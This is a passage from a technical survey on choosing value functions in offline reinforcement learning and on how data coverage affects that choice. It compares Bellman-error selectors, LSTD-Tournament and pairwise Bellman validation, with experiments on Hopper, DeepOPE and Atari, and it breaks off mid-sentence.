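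Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose two selectors that estimate Bellman errors. For each candidate $Q_i$, they simulate one step in simulator $M_j$ and continue in $M_i$, which gives what the Bellman update of $Q_i$ would be if $M_j$ were correct. Repeating this for all $m$ simulators gives a set $\mathcal{G}_i$ of $m$ functions. If the true environment is among the simulators, $\mathcal{G}_i$ contains the true update $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_i$.

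The regression-based selector picks the function in $\mathcal{G}_i$ that best predicts the recorded rewards plus discounted next values, then scores $Q_i$ by its average squared distance from that function. At the clinic, suppose one simulator has the true cure rate of 0.75 and the other assumes that treatment always works, which implies a value of 4 for treating. Updating that value gives 3.8 under the correct simulator and 4 under the other. The update to 3.8 fits the data better, and its difference from 4 is the Bellman error of 0.2. Bellman residual minimization failed on the same two candidates earlier because its class did not contain the value 3.8.

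With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the return is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{152\, C_2 \log(4m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C_2$ is the second moment of the density ratio. The data therefore need to cover only the target policy.

The sign-flip selector uses the absolute Bellman error. It averages the TD errors of $Q_i$ after reversing their sign wherever $Q_i$ is below a function $g$ in $\mathcal{G}_i$, and takes the largest average over all $g$. With the correct $g$, all the Bellman errors become positive and cannot cancel, while the noise still averages out. The proof gives an error of at most

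$$\frac{4\, C_\infty V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{n}},$$

although the published theorem omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because the largest density ratio $C_\infty$ is outside the square root, the required number of records grows with its square. At the clinic that factor is 25, compared with a $C_2$ of 2.375 for the regression-based selector.

Both selectors simulate every combination of two simulators from every recorded pair, so their computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. The guarantees also require a correct simulator among the candidates. If every simulator of the clinic used a cure rate of 0.9 or more, no function in $\mathcal{G}_i$ would be the true update.

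### Pairwise Bellman validation: differences between candidates

Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), from van der Laan and colleagues, also averages TD errors without squaring them, but it multiplies them by differences between candidates. The reason is an identity for a candidate's error $\Delta_i = Q_i - Q^\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Delta_i(s,a)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\right] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Delta_i(s,a)\,(\Delta_i(s,a) - \gamma \Delta_i(s',\pi))\right].$$

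The right-hand side is quadratic in the error $\Delta_i$, so it can measure how wrong the candidate $Q_i$ is. The error is unknown, but if another candidate $Q_j$ is close to $Q^\pi$, then $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$ is close to $\Delta_i$. Which candidate is close to $Q^\pi$ is also unknown, so PBV tries them all and keeps the worst result.

With averages over the validation records, the score of $Q_i$ against $Q_j$ is

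$$\left|\text{avg}\; h_{ij}(s,a)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\right| - \tfrac{1}{4}\left|\text{avg}\; h_{ij}(s,a)\,(h_{ij}(s,a) - \gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi))\right|.$$

The second term is a penalty, needed when no candidate is exactly right. Without it, a very poor opponent could give the best candidate a high score, because a large difference between the two magnifies even a small Bellman error. The first term grows in proportion to the difference and the penalty grows with its square, which limits the influence of distant opponents. The zero function also serves as an opponent, although the method cannot select it.

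At the clinic, with unlimited data, the candidate that values treating at 4 scores $0.0025 - 0.0006 = 0.0019$ against the true Q-function. PBV selects the true Q-function because its worst score is 0.

#### The unweighted form

The identity is useful only if the quadratic expression is not close to zero for a large error. The guarantee therefore assumes coercivity, meaning that for some $\kappa > 0$,

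$$\left|\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[h(s,a)\,(h(s,a) - \gamma h(s',\pi))\right]\right| \ge \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2]$$

for the difference $h$ between the best candidate and each other one, including the zero function. Both sides scale with the square of $h$, so making two candidates more similar does not change $\kappa$. In the clinic example, $\kappa$ is 0.12 with 5% treated sick patients, whether the rival's cure rate is 0, 0.52 or 0.72. It falls to 0.0012 with 0.05% and to 0 with none. Unlike $\sigma_{\min}$, it separates poor coverage from near-identical candidates.

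If $Q_k$ is the best candidate, the root mean square error of the selected one over the data is at most the error of $Q_k$ plus

$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(Q_k - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q_k)^2]} + \frac{\text{constant}}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12m/\delta)}{n\, g}}.$$

The number $g$ is 1 for independent records and smaller for records from one long trajectory, because neighbouring records carry overlapping information. For example, 3,200 records count as 160 independent ones if $g$ is 0.05.

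This guarantee concerns the Q-function's error over the data distribution. A guarantee for the return also requires the data to include the target policy's first actions. At the clinic, every trajectory starts with treating a sick patient, a state-action pair that makes up 5% of the data. If the Q-function is wrong only on that pair, the error in the return can be $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times the root-mean-square error over the data.

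Coercivity holds with $\kappa = 1-\gamma$ if the target policy collected the data and the state-action distribution stays the same from step to step. It also holds if $\gamma^2 C_1 < 1$. Here $C_1$ is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's probability one step after the recorded pairs, when the target policy chooses the next action, to its probability in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second condition requires $C_1$ to be below about 1.02. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since coercivity still holds at the clinic, where $\gamma^2 C_1$ is 5.9.

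It can also fail when ordinary coverage is good, as in the two-state example where LSTDQ could not identify the correct parameter. Let the true Q-function, which is zero, compete with one that has values 1 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong candidate's Bellman errors are $-0.8$ and $0.2$. If a third of the records come from the first state, the average of its values times its TD errors is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-0.8) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 \times 0.2 = 0.$$

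Both unweighted PBV and LSTD-Tournament then give the two candidates the same score. The squared TD error would identify the right one, since nothing in this environment is random.

#### The importance-weighted form

Importance-weighted PBV multiplies every term in the two averages by the density ratio $w = d^\pi/\mu$, so that the averages are taken over the target policy's occupancy. Under that occupancy, the quadratic expression is always at least $1-\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the average squared error, so coercivity no longer has to be assumed. In the two-state example, the target policy's occupancy is 0.1 for the first state and 0.9 for the second, so the average becomes $-0.08 + 0.36 = 0.28$ and the method rejects the wrong candidate.

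This approach requires an estimate of the ratio $w$. The selected Q-function's error is now averaged over the target policy's visits. Apart from constants, its bound multiplies the best candidate's error by $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, the sampling error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the error in the ratio by $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 10, 100 and 1,000, so the bound is most sensitive to errors in the ratio.

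#### The occupancy-ratio form

Methods that estimate $w$ have settings of their own, so van der Laan and colleagues also provide a selector for candidate ratios $w_1, \dots, w_M$. It relies on the balance equation for visits. For any function $\ell$ of states and actions, the true ratio satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w(s,a)\,(\ell(s,a) - \gamma \ell(s',\pi))\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[\ell],$$

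where the right-hand side averages over the target policy's first state-action pairs. The selector measures how badly each candidate violates this equation when $\ell$ is $\log(w_a/w_b)$, the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates. It subtracts a penalty based on the distance between them and keeps the worst result over all opponents.

For this form, the data must contain the target policy's starting pairs and every pair the policy could reach one step after any recorded pair. Records from other policies can add to this requirement, because they may lead to states the target policy would never visit on its own. The candidate ratios must also be positive and bounded, but the form needs neither coercivity nor an invertible matrix.

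Van der Laan and colleagues recommend discarding ratios with a small effective sample size, and suggest a cut-off of 1% or 5% of $n$. The effective sample size is $n$ times the square of the average weight, divided by the average of the squared weights. For the correct ratio, this equals $n/C_2$. At the clinic, 1,000 records have an effective size of about 420. If the target policy collected less than 5% of the data and the other records have no overlap with it, the 5% cut-off would discard the correct ratio. Van der Laan and colleagues also recommend raising the selected weights to a power below 1, which makes them less extreme and moves the method towards its unweighted form.

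### Comparing the requirements

The guarantees bound different errors, so the sample sizes below show only how the required data grows with coverage and accuracy. They omit constants, logarithms and factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For BVFT, $\varepsilon$ is the loss of the chosen policy as a fraction of $V_{\max}$. For LSTD-Tournament and the simulator-based methods, it is the error in the return, and for PBV it is the error in the selected function. The PBV sample sizes assume that one candidate is exactly right.

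| Method | What the candidates or helper functions must satisfy | Coverage quantity | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | Transitions must be deterministic | Density ratio of the target policy | No guarantee if transitions are random |
| SBV | Regression recovers Bellman updates; one candidate has a small Bellman error | Smallest data frequency, $\psi$ | No finite-sample result |
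| IBES | Regression recovers Bellman errors; one candidate has a small Bellman error | Largest density ratio over all candidate policies and an optimal one | Depends on the regression class |
| BVFT | One candidate is close to the true Q-function | One-step coefficient, $C = C_{\mathcal{S}} C_{\mathcal{A}}$ | $C^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
| LSTD-Tournament | One candidate is the true Q-function | $\sigma_{\min}$ of each pairwise matrix that includes the true one | $1/(\sigma_{\min}^2 \varepsilon^2)$ |
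| Regression among simulators | One simulator is correct | Second moment of the density ratio, $C_2$ | $C_2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sign-flip among simulators | One simulator is correct | Largest density ratio, $C_\infty$ | $C_\infty^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Unweighted PBV | One candidate has a small error and a small Bellman error | Coercivity constant, $\kappa$ | $1/(\kappa^2 \varepsilon^2)$ |
| Importance-weighted PBV | One Q-function and one ratio are nearly right | One-step coverage; positive, bounded ratios | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
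| Occupancy-ratio PBV | One ratio is nearly right | One-step coverage; positive, bounded ratios | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

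## What happens to selection in experiments as coverage falls?

Selection errors usually grow as coverage falls. With the same candidates and target policies on a simulated hopping robot, data from a badly matched behaviour policy made the average errors of five selectors 1.8 to 3 times as large. But few experiments measure coverage, and choosing candidates by Bellman error can fail even on data from the target policy.

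### Simulators as candidates

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested selectors on Hopper, a standard simulation of a one-legged robot. They used altered copies of the simulator as candidates instead of trained networks, because training such networks is often unstable. One grid of 15 simulators varies gravity from −51 to −9 in steps of 3. Another keeps gravity at −30 and varies the strength of random forces on the robot from 10 to 100. In the main experiments, one of the 15 simulators also serves as the real environment, so the candidates include the correct one.

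A selector needs each candidate's value only at the recorded state-action pairs and the states that followed them, which is 6,400 values for a dataset of 3,200 transitions. The researchers estimated each value by averaging 128 simulated trajectories (rollouts) of up to 1,024 steps, so each combination of candidate and target policy required 819,200 rollouts.

The ten target policies are snapshots from a single training run. In the main experiments, the behaviour policy is a randomized version of one of them that takes the original policy's action 70% of the time and adds noise to it otherwise. The real environment is either the middle simulator in a grid or one at either end. A selector's error is the difference between a target policy's return in the chosen simulator and its return in the real environment, averaged over the target policies.

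LSTD-Tournament performed reliably with these data. It tests each candidate's temporal-difference (TD) errors against the values of all the candidates. Other selectors sometimes beat it but failed badly when the real environment changed. For example, the selector that compares each simulator's predicted next state with the recorded one did poorly when the random forces were strong, as theory predicts. BVFT performed much like the squared TD error, probably because 3,200 records are too few to form useful groups. In a smaller test with five candidates, LSTD-Tournament also generally outperformed selectors that can query the simulators, although the researchers had expected those to do better because they have more information.

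The difficulty of selection also depends on how much the candidates differ. In tests with three evenly spaced simulators, errors were largest at intermediate spacings. Confusing two nearly identical simulators does little harm, and very different ones are easy to tell apart. The effect of poor coverage may therefore be larger or smaller with other candidates.

### Varying the target policy's share of the data

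The mixture experiment varies only the data. It uses one target policy, the 15 gravity simulators and records from two sources. One source is the target policy itself. The other is a policy that the researchers trained to be very different, using another network architecture and an environment with random forces of strength 100 and gravity −60, which is outside the range of the candidate simulators.

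Liu, Zhao and colleagues mixed data from the two policies, taking a fraction $\lambda$ from the target policy and the rest from the other. Most selectors became less accurate as $\lambda$ fell toward zero. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the values. The target is policy 7 in the paper's text but policy 8 in its table of settings. Van der Laan and colleagues reran the experiment with eight values of $\lambda$ and used policy 8, which matches the released code.

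The target share limits the density ratio to about $1/\lambda$, so this design controls coverage more directly than most. But the rerun kept the total at 3,200 records, so lowering $\lambda$ also removes target-policy records, leaving only 320 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The other records might mislead the selector, or there might be too few from the target policy. Running the selectors on those 320 records alone would show which. The 2021 experiments with random data kept the target-policy sample fixed, but they tested estimators, not selectors.

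### Removing the target policy's data altogether

Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiments with poorly covering behaviour policies and no data from the target policies. No selector did well throughout. LSTD-Tournament was generally the most reliable, but it did worse than random choice in one gravity-grid environment. The selector that compares next states did well on the gravity grid but failed badly on the noise grid.

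Selection succeeds on the gravity grid because one gravity constant governs every state, so any jump or fall provides information about it, even one that the target policy would never make. Poor coverage of the target policy's visits therefore need not make selection hard when the candidates are simulators with an unknown constant shared across states. A selector given only Q-values cannot use this information directly.

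Van der Laan and colleagues reused the released data and candidates to test pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which multiplies TD errors by differences between candidates. Their averages make it possible to compare the two kinds of data:

| Selector | Main data | Poor coverage | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 3.0 times |
| Importance-weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 2.3 times |
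| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled features | 3.09 | 8.04 | 2.6 times |
| LSTD-Tournament, original features | 2.46 | 6.50 | 2.6 times |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 1.8 times |

The errors are in the task's units of return. Each column averages 60 cases, with ten target policies in each of six combinations of grid and real environment. The table leaves out random selection, so it does not show which selectors still beat guessing when coverage is poor.

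With poor coverage, unweighted PBV's average error was 2.78 lower than that of LSTD-Tournament with rescaled features (95% interval 0.29 to 5.49). It was 1.24 lower than that of LSTD-Tournament with the original features, but that interval includes zero. Most of this smaller advantage comes from PBV also comparing every candidate with the zero function. Without that comparison, PBV's error rises from 5.26 to 6.33, close to the 6.50 of LSTD-Tournament with the original features. On the main data, removing the comparison makes almost no difference.

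Importance weighting did not help with poor coverage. Weights cannot replace visits that are missing from the data, and the researchers also made the weights much less extreme by capping each one at 50 and raising it to the power 1/5, which turns a 50-fold difference between two weights into a 2.2-fold one. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the original behaviour policies were no longer available and the researchers had to reconstruct them and collect extra data to estimate the weights.

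### Experiments with controlled overlap

Van der Laan and colleagues collected new data with known overlap to test weighting where it could work. At the start of each trajectory, they picked one policy at random and followed it to the end. They chose from ten policies for Hopper and eleven for each task in DeepOPE, a public benchmark for off-policy evaluation. Each policy in the mixture served in turn as the target, so the target supplied on average a tenth of the trajectories for Hopper and an eleventh for each DeepOPE task.

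The target policy's share of the records can be quite different from its share of the trajectories, because a robot that falls ends its trajectory early. If nine other policies each run for 1,000 steps and the target policy falls after 100, it supplies a tenth of the trajectories but only about 1% of the records. A limit of 10 on the density ratio would then be far too low.

The candidates here were 60 networks that FQE had trained with different architectures, learning rates and training lengths. The researchers also tested such networks on DeepOPE's target policies with standard offline datasets, where they did not control the overlap. That test has 220 cases: four simulated robots, five datasets for each and eleven target policies. With 3,200 validation records, the average errors were:

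| Selector | Hopper, controlled | DeepOPE, controlled | DeepOPE, standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted PBV | 12.85 | 0.088 | 0.598 |
| Unweighted PBV | 16.61 | 0.091 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled features | 14.56 | 0.106 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original features | 16.05 | 0.119 | 0.587 |

The DeepOPE errors are fractions of the difference in return between the best and worst target policies. The typical error is about 10% of that difference with controlled overlap but about 60% on the standard data, which is too large for most practical comparisons.

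This improvement cannot be attributed to better coverage alone, because the two DeepOPE tests also use different candidates. Networks trained on data with more overlap are likely to be more accurate before any selection. The Hopper errors also show how much the candidates matter, since these errors are larger with controlled overlap than with poor coverage and simulators as candidates.

On the standard DeepOPE data, increasing the validation set from 3,200 to 51,200 records barely changed the errors. Unweighted PBV went from 0.599 to 0.601, and LSTD-Tournament with the original features went from 0.587 to 0.582. Chance variation in the validation sample is therefore not the main problem. The data may not cover what the target policies do, or all 60 candidates may be inaccurate. The best candidate's error would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include it.

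With controlled overlap, importance-weighted PBV had the lowest average error at every sample size tested. The evidence for this advantage is weak on Hopper, where the intervals for its differences from the other three selectors all include zero. On DeepOPE, importance-weighted PBV differs more clearly from both versions of LSTD-Tournament, but its difference from unweighted PBV is only 0.003. These intervals are based on six groups of cases for Hopper and four robots for DeepOPE.

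The best amount of flattening changed with the sample size. On controlled Hopper, raising the weights to the power 1/5 gave lower errors than taking their square root when there were 3,200 records, but higher errors when there were 51,200. More accurate weights did not reliably give more accurate return estimates, because extreme weights add variance even when they are correct.

### Atari: weak rankings and unmeasured coverage

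Before turning to Atari games, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues varied coverage in two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot. They compared FQE with IBES, which chooses the candidate with the smallest estimated Bellman error. One dataset covered all the candidate policies, and another added varied trajectories from a nearly optimal policy. With about 1,000 episodes, FQE chose good policies from data that covered the candidates. IBES did better when the data included the nearly optimal trajectories, especially in CartPole, which fits its requirement that the data also cover an optimal policy.

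The added trajectories did not always help FQE. In a version of CartPole with random transitions, FQE often chose badly because it greatly overestimated the value of one candidate.

The 90 Atari policies mentioned earlier came from Conservative Q-Learning with different numbers of training steps and different penalties on unsupported actions. The researchers ran FQE on five evaluation datasets. If there are no ties, the rank correlation of 0.12 on Seaquest means FQE put 56% of policy pairs in the right order, and the 0.02 on Breakout means 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

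Each correlation appears to pool the estimates from all five datasets, although a team would normally rank its policies using only one. If FQE gives higher estimates on some datasets than on others, pooling lowers the correlation even when FQE ranks the policies well on each dataset. The low correlations therefore may not measure how well FQE ranks policies on any one dataset.

In their Atari experiments, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues drew a million transitions from different stages of another agent's training to promote coverage. They trained candidates on half of them and kept the other half for selection. FQE, IBES and a combination of the two all failed to beat random selection consistently across five repetitions. They say coverage "might be poor" because the data had not been collected specifically to cover the candidates, but they did not measure it.

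Factors other than coverage could also cause that failure. On Breakout, IBES tended to choose candidates with little training when all the candidates came from the first half of training. None of them was close to the optimal Q-function, and the least trained ones had small values, which led to small estimated Bellman errors. Better data would not remove this tendency. IBES performed better with candidates from the second half of training, which were more likely to include a good one.

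### Is the Bellman error at fault, or the data?

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the size of the Bellman error is a poor guide to a candidate's accuracy. Part of their argument is the earlier point about missing transitions. The other part applies even with full coverage. If $\Delta = Q - Q^\pi$ is the candidate's error, its Bellman error is

$$\Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\Delta(s',\pi)\right].$$

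Value errors of the same sign at successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a candidate whose values are all too high by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its values are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, they are just as far from the truth, but the average absolute Bellman error is 1. When both errors are averaged over the target policy's own visits, a Bellman error of 1 can occur with a value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

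To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots with deterministic transitions, which avoid the double-sampling problem. They trained networks in three ways: by minimizing the squared Bellman error directly, by FQE, and by regression on the returns that followed each recorded pair. In one experiment, the data were a single complete trajectory of the target policy, 1,000 steps long, so no relevant transition was missing. The table gives the average absolute Bellman error of each network, followed by its average absolute value error:

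| Task | Direct minimization | FQE | Regression on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.157 / 8.87 | 0.163 / 1.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 / 4.50 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.06 |

Choosing the network with the smallest Bellman error would select the least accurate one on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and the most accurate one on Ant and Humanoid. With a million transitions from the target policy, directly minimizing the Bellman error again gave the smallest Bellman errors and usually the largest value errors.

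Liu, Zhao and colleagues accept much of this criticism but disagree that selectors should abandon Bellman errors. They argue that there is no clear alternative, and that poor performance often comes from a lack of coverage, which makes the task hard for any algorithm. They also object to judging a selector by the correlation between Bellman errors and value errors. They would judge it instead by the error in the return of the candidate it selects.

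Their defence includes methods that do not square the Bellman error, such as LSTD-Tournament, and the sign of the error matters when ranking candidates. On the target policy's own data, the candidate that is too high by 1 everywhere has an average Bellman error of 0.01. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 1, which is exactly the error in its estimated return. The candidate with random errors has an average Bellman error near zero, and its estimated return, averaged over many starting states, is nearly right. For estimating a return, the average Bellman error therefore ranks the two candidates correctly, while the squared Bellman error reverses them.

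Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that every metric has failure cases when the dataset is incomplete. So both groups accept that missing data can make any selector fail, but they disagree about how much of the failure seen in practice is due to missing data.

### What the noisy datasets show

Coverage cannot explain the single-trajectory results, but it probably explains part of what happened when Fujimoto and colleagues changed the behaviour policy. They added increasing amounts of noise to the target policy's actions. The noise level sets both the probability of a completely random action and the standard deviation of the noise added to the actions. On Humanoid, the results were:

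| Noise level | Direct minimization: squared Bellman error | Value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

As the noise grew, direct minimization satisfied the Bellman equation more closely on the recorded data, but its value error stayed above 60% of the average true value. Its estimates were usually closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target policy's. On the noisiest datasets, it converged to the same value even when the target policy was much weaker, so the estimate hardly depended on the target policy.

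FQE had a larger Bellman error but a smaller value error than the other network in all 25 comparisons with noisy data (five tasks at five noise levels). Choosing the network with the smaller Bellman error would have picked the one with the less accurate values every time. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the other network's objective caused its failure, since FQE succeeded on the same data.

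This is good evidence against the claim that no algorithm could have succeeded on those datasets. Their coverage was very poor by the strict definition. The target policy is deterministic and the noise is continuous, so the data almost never contain the exact action the target policy would take. The density ratio is therefore infinite at nearly every state-action pair the policy visits, even at a noise level of 0.1. FQE succeeded because its networks generalized from similar actions. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs, which concern the worst-case environment, where similar actions need not have similar values.

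However, FQE's success is evidence only that it trains Q-functions well. The loss it minimizes predicted accuracy no better than the Bellman error did, so a team with several FQE networks would still need a way to choose among them.

Another result favours the coverage explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues correlated the Bellman errors and value errors of networks trained by direct minimization on datasets with different noise levels. On data from the target policy, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five tasks. On data with a noise level of 0.1, the same networks had correlations between −0.46 and −0.83. Among networks trained in the same way, the Bellman error therefore went from informative to misleading when the data changed slightly. The value errors were also measured on the changed data, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect on the Bellman error, but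 a reversal on all five tasks is hard to explain without the change in data.

### What would separate the two explanations

A direct test would keep the target policy and candidates fixed and vary only the share of data that comes from the target policy. If poor coverage causes the failures, then with all the data from the target policy, selection by squared Bellman error should yield a candidate nearly as good as the best one. If the objective is at fault, selection by squared Bellman error should still yield poor candidates with that data, while another selector does better on the same records.

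The Hopper mixture experiment comes close to this test but differs from the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues in two ways. First, the correct simulator is on its list of candidates, and with enough suitable data that candidate's Bellman error is essentially zero. The cancellation problem arises when every candidate is somewhat wrong, as trained networks are. Second, the Hopper transitions are random, which gives the squared TD error a bias that is absent in deterministic tasks. Running the mixture without random forces, once with the correct simulator on the list and once without it, would remove both differences.

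Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied how far the candidates were from the real environment, and errors rose similarly for all the selectors. This result gives no sign that the lack of a correct candidate hurts Bellman-error methods more than others. But the environments had random forces, so the result does not isolate the cancellation problem.

The existing Hopper averages suggest that both explanations are partly right. The squared TD error has an average error of 12.02 with poor coverage. Better data reduce this to 6.75, switching to unweighted PBV with the poor data reduces it to 5.26, and doing both reduces it to 1.78. Some of the gain from switching comes from avoiding the bias that random transitions cause, so these figures do not measure the cancellation problem by itself.

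Even if every tested selector failed on a dataset, a better one might still succeed. The failure can be attributed to the data only if the earlier two-environment argument applies. Researchers can check this in simulation by choosing two candidate environments that give the target policy different returns, generating many datasets from each with the same behaviour policy, and testing whether anything distinguishes them. On the gravity grid, something probably does, since comparing next states worked there despite poor coverage.

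## What can be done when coverage is poor or unknown?

A team with poor coverage can choose a policy more cautiously, cap the influence of rare records, report a range instead of a single number, or run a few trials. The first two make better use of the existing records, but making up for missing records requires an assumption or new data.

### What the records can show about coverage

Checks on the records can reveal poor coverage but cannot prove that coverage is good, because they use only the pairs that the data contain. For example, the computed effective sample size can be far too high when an important pair is missing. Suppose the earlier pair $x$ has an occupancy of 0.1 and a probability of 0.0001 in the data, and the density ratio is the same at all other pairs, about 0.9. The second moment of the ratio is then about 101, so 3,200 records are equivalent to about 32 from the target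 policy. But 73% of such datasets contain no record of $x$, so every weight in them is 0.9 and the computed effective sample size is 3,200. A single record of $x$ would reduce it to 15.

The average weight gives a better warning if the analyst knows the true ratios. This average should be close to 1, but without $x$ it is 0.9. The test works for one-step decisions with logged action probabilities. Over many steps, the analyst has to estimate the ratios. The balance equation behind most estimation methods forces the estimated weights to average 1 on the records, which hides the shortfall.

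For linear methods, an analyst can compute an empirical version of the feature-dynamics coverage coefficient $C_\phi$ from estimated matrices. Amortila and colleagues set this empirical coefficient to infinity if $\hat{A}$, the estimate of the LSTDQ matrix $A$, has no inverse. LSTDQ implicitly gives each record the weight $(1-\gamma)\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\phi(s,a)$, and $C_\phi$ is the mean square of these weights, so it is closely related to the effective sample size.

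Whether the coefficient reveals poor coverage depends on the features. Suppose the clinic had never treated anyone, and half its records came from sick patients. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, $\hat{A}$ has no inverse, so the coefficient correctly signals a problem. (It would also signal a problem if the only missing pair were treating recovered patients, although that gap is harmless.) With one feature per state, which assumes that treating and waiting are equally good, the coefficient is 2. That looks better than the 2.375 for the clinic's actual records, yet LSTDQ estimates a return of 0 instead of 3.75.

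An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the data include the target policy's action in each recorded state. But this check will miss states that only the new treatment would cause, such as an unknown complication.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

Pessimistic selection picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. Suppose a clinic compares three treatments by their recovery rates. Each lower bound below is the observed rate minus a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(120)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of patients given that treatment. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% probability that all three true rates lie within these margins of the observed rates.

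| Treatment | Patients | Observed rate | Lower bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| B | 100 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

C has the highest observed rate but is the worst treatment. A has the highest lower bound, and it cures 9 percentage points more patients than C but 6 points fewer than B.

Pessimism helps because it stops a lucky result from a few patients from deciding the choice. It does not make the evaluation more accurate, since the lower bound is a worse estimate of the true rate than the observed rate is for all three treatments. The chosen treatment's true rate is at least its own lower bound, which is at least B's lower bound. B's lower bound is at most two margins below B's true rate, so the loss is at most 0.31, or 0.10 if B had 1,000 patients. This guarantee does not depend on how many patients received C,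 which is why pessimistic methods can work with single-policy coverage.

The same rule helps little with value-function selection. Between $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, the candidates for the two environments with identical data, it would pick the lower one and be off by 10 whenever the other was right. It also can't identify a good treatment that nobody has tried, because that treatment's lower bound is zero. Finally, the rule needs valid margins, which can be calculated from patient counts here, but there is no comparable formula for a network trained by FQE.

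### Choosing the model class at the same time

The lower bounds usually come from a model, and the team must choose that too. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, study this choice for one-step decisions with several linear model classes. For a class with $d$ features, a pessimistic learner's loss relative to any policy $\pi$ is at most about

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\phi(s,\pi(s))^\top V^{-1}\phi(s,\pi(s))}\right],$$

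where $V$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records, with a small regularization term. The approximation error $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the class fits the rewards, $d$ measures its complexity, and the expectation measures coverage.

A richer class can reduce approximation error but make coverage worse. In the earlier dosing example, half the patients received dose 1 and half received dose 3. A model that predicts the same outcome for every dose has a coverage term of 1 at every dose. A straight line can fit more patterns of outcomes, but it has two features, and its coverage term at dose 6 is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1.

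Ideally, a selection method would do almost as well as if it had known the best model class in advance. Supervised learning methods can do this when only approximation error and complexity matter. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* proves that no method can do so in general when coverage matters too. A method's loss can exceed the best class's bound by any factor, even if the classes are nested (each contains the previous one).

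For example, say all $n$ patients received treatment 1, and 40% recovered. A one-feature class assumes that treatment 2 cures twice as many patients as treatment 1, while a two-feature class gives each treatment its own rate. In one possible world, treatment 2 cures 80% of patients, so the one-feature class is right and would lead the learner to choose treatment 2. In another, treatment 2 cures only 10%, and the two-feature class would lead the learner to choose treatment 1. The best class's bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in both worlds. But the data are the same in both, so any selection rule has an average recovery rate at least 0.17 below the better treatment's in one of them.

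The theorem rules out a universal method, but it does not show that every collection of classes is hard. Methods that ignore one of the three sources of error are also still possible. For instance, if every class fits the rewards exactly, the learner can compute lower bounds on each action's reward under all the classes and take the action with the highest bound. If some classes are wrong, the guarantee includes the sum of all the classes' approximation errors. In the example, this rule could choose treatment 2 in the world where that treatment cures only 10%.

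Lee and colleagues contrast their result with estimator selection for a single target policy, where an earlier method can balance approximation error against complexity if the estimators are suitably ordered. Policy learning is harder because each candidate policy has its own coverage.

### Capping extreme weights

Density ratios can be finite everywhere and still have no upper limit. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue where the target policy lets in more customers than the policy that collected the data. If the queue has length $k$ with probability $0.5^{k+1}$ in the data and $0.2 \times 0.8^k$ under the target policy, the ratio is $0.4 \times 1.6^k$, which is unbounded and has an infinite second moment.

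Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps the estimated state ratio $\hat{w}$ at a level $\tau$. In the notation used here, with $T$ consecutive records from one long trajectory, it is

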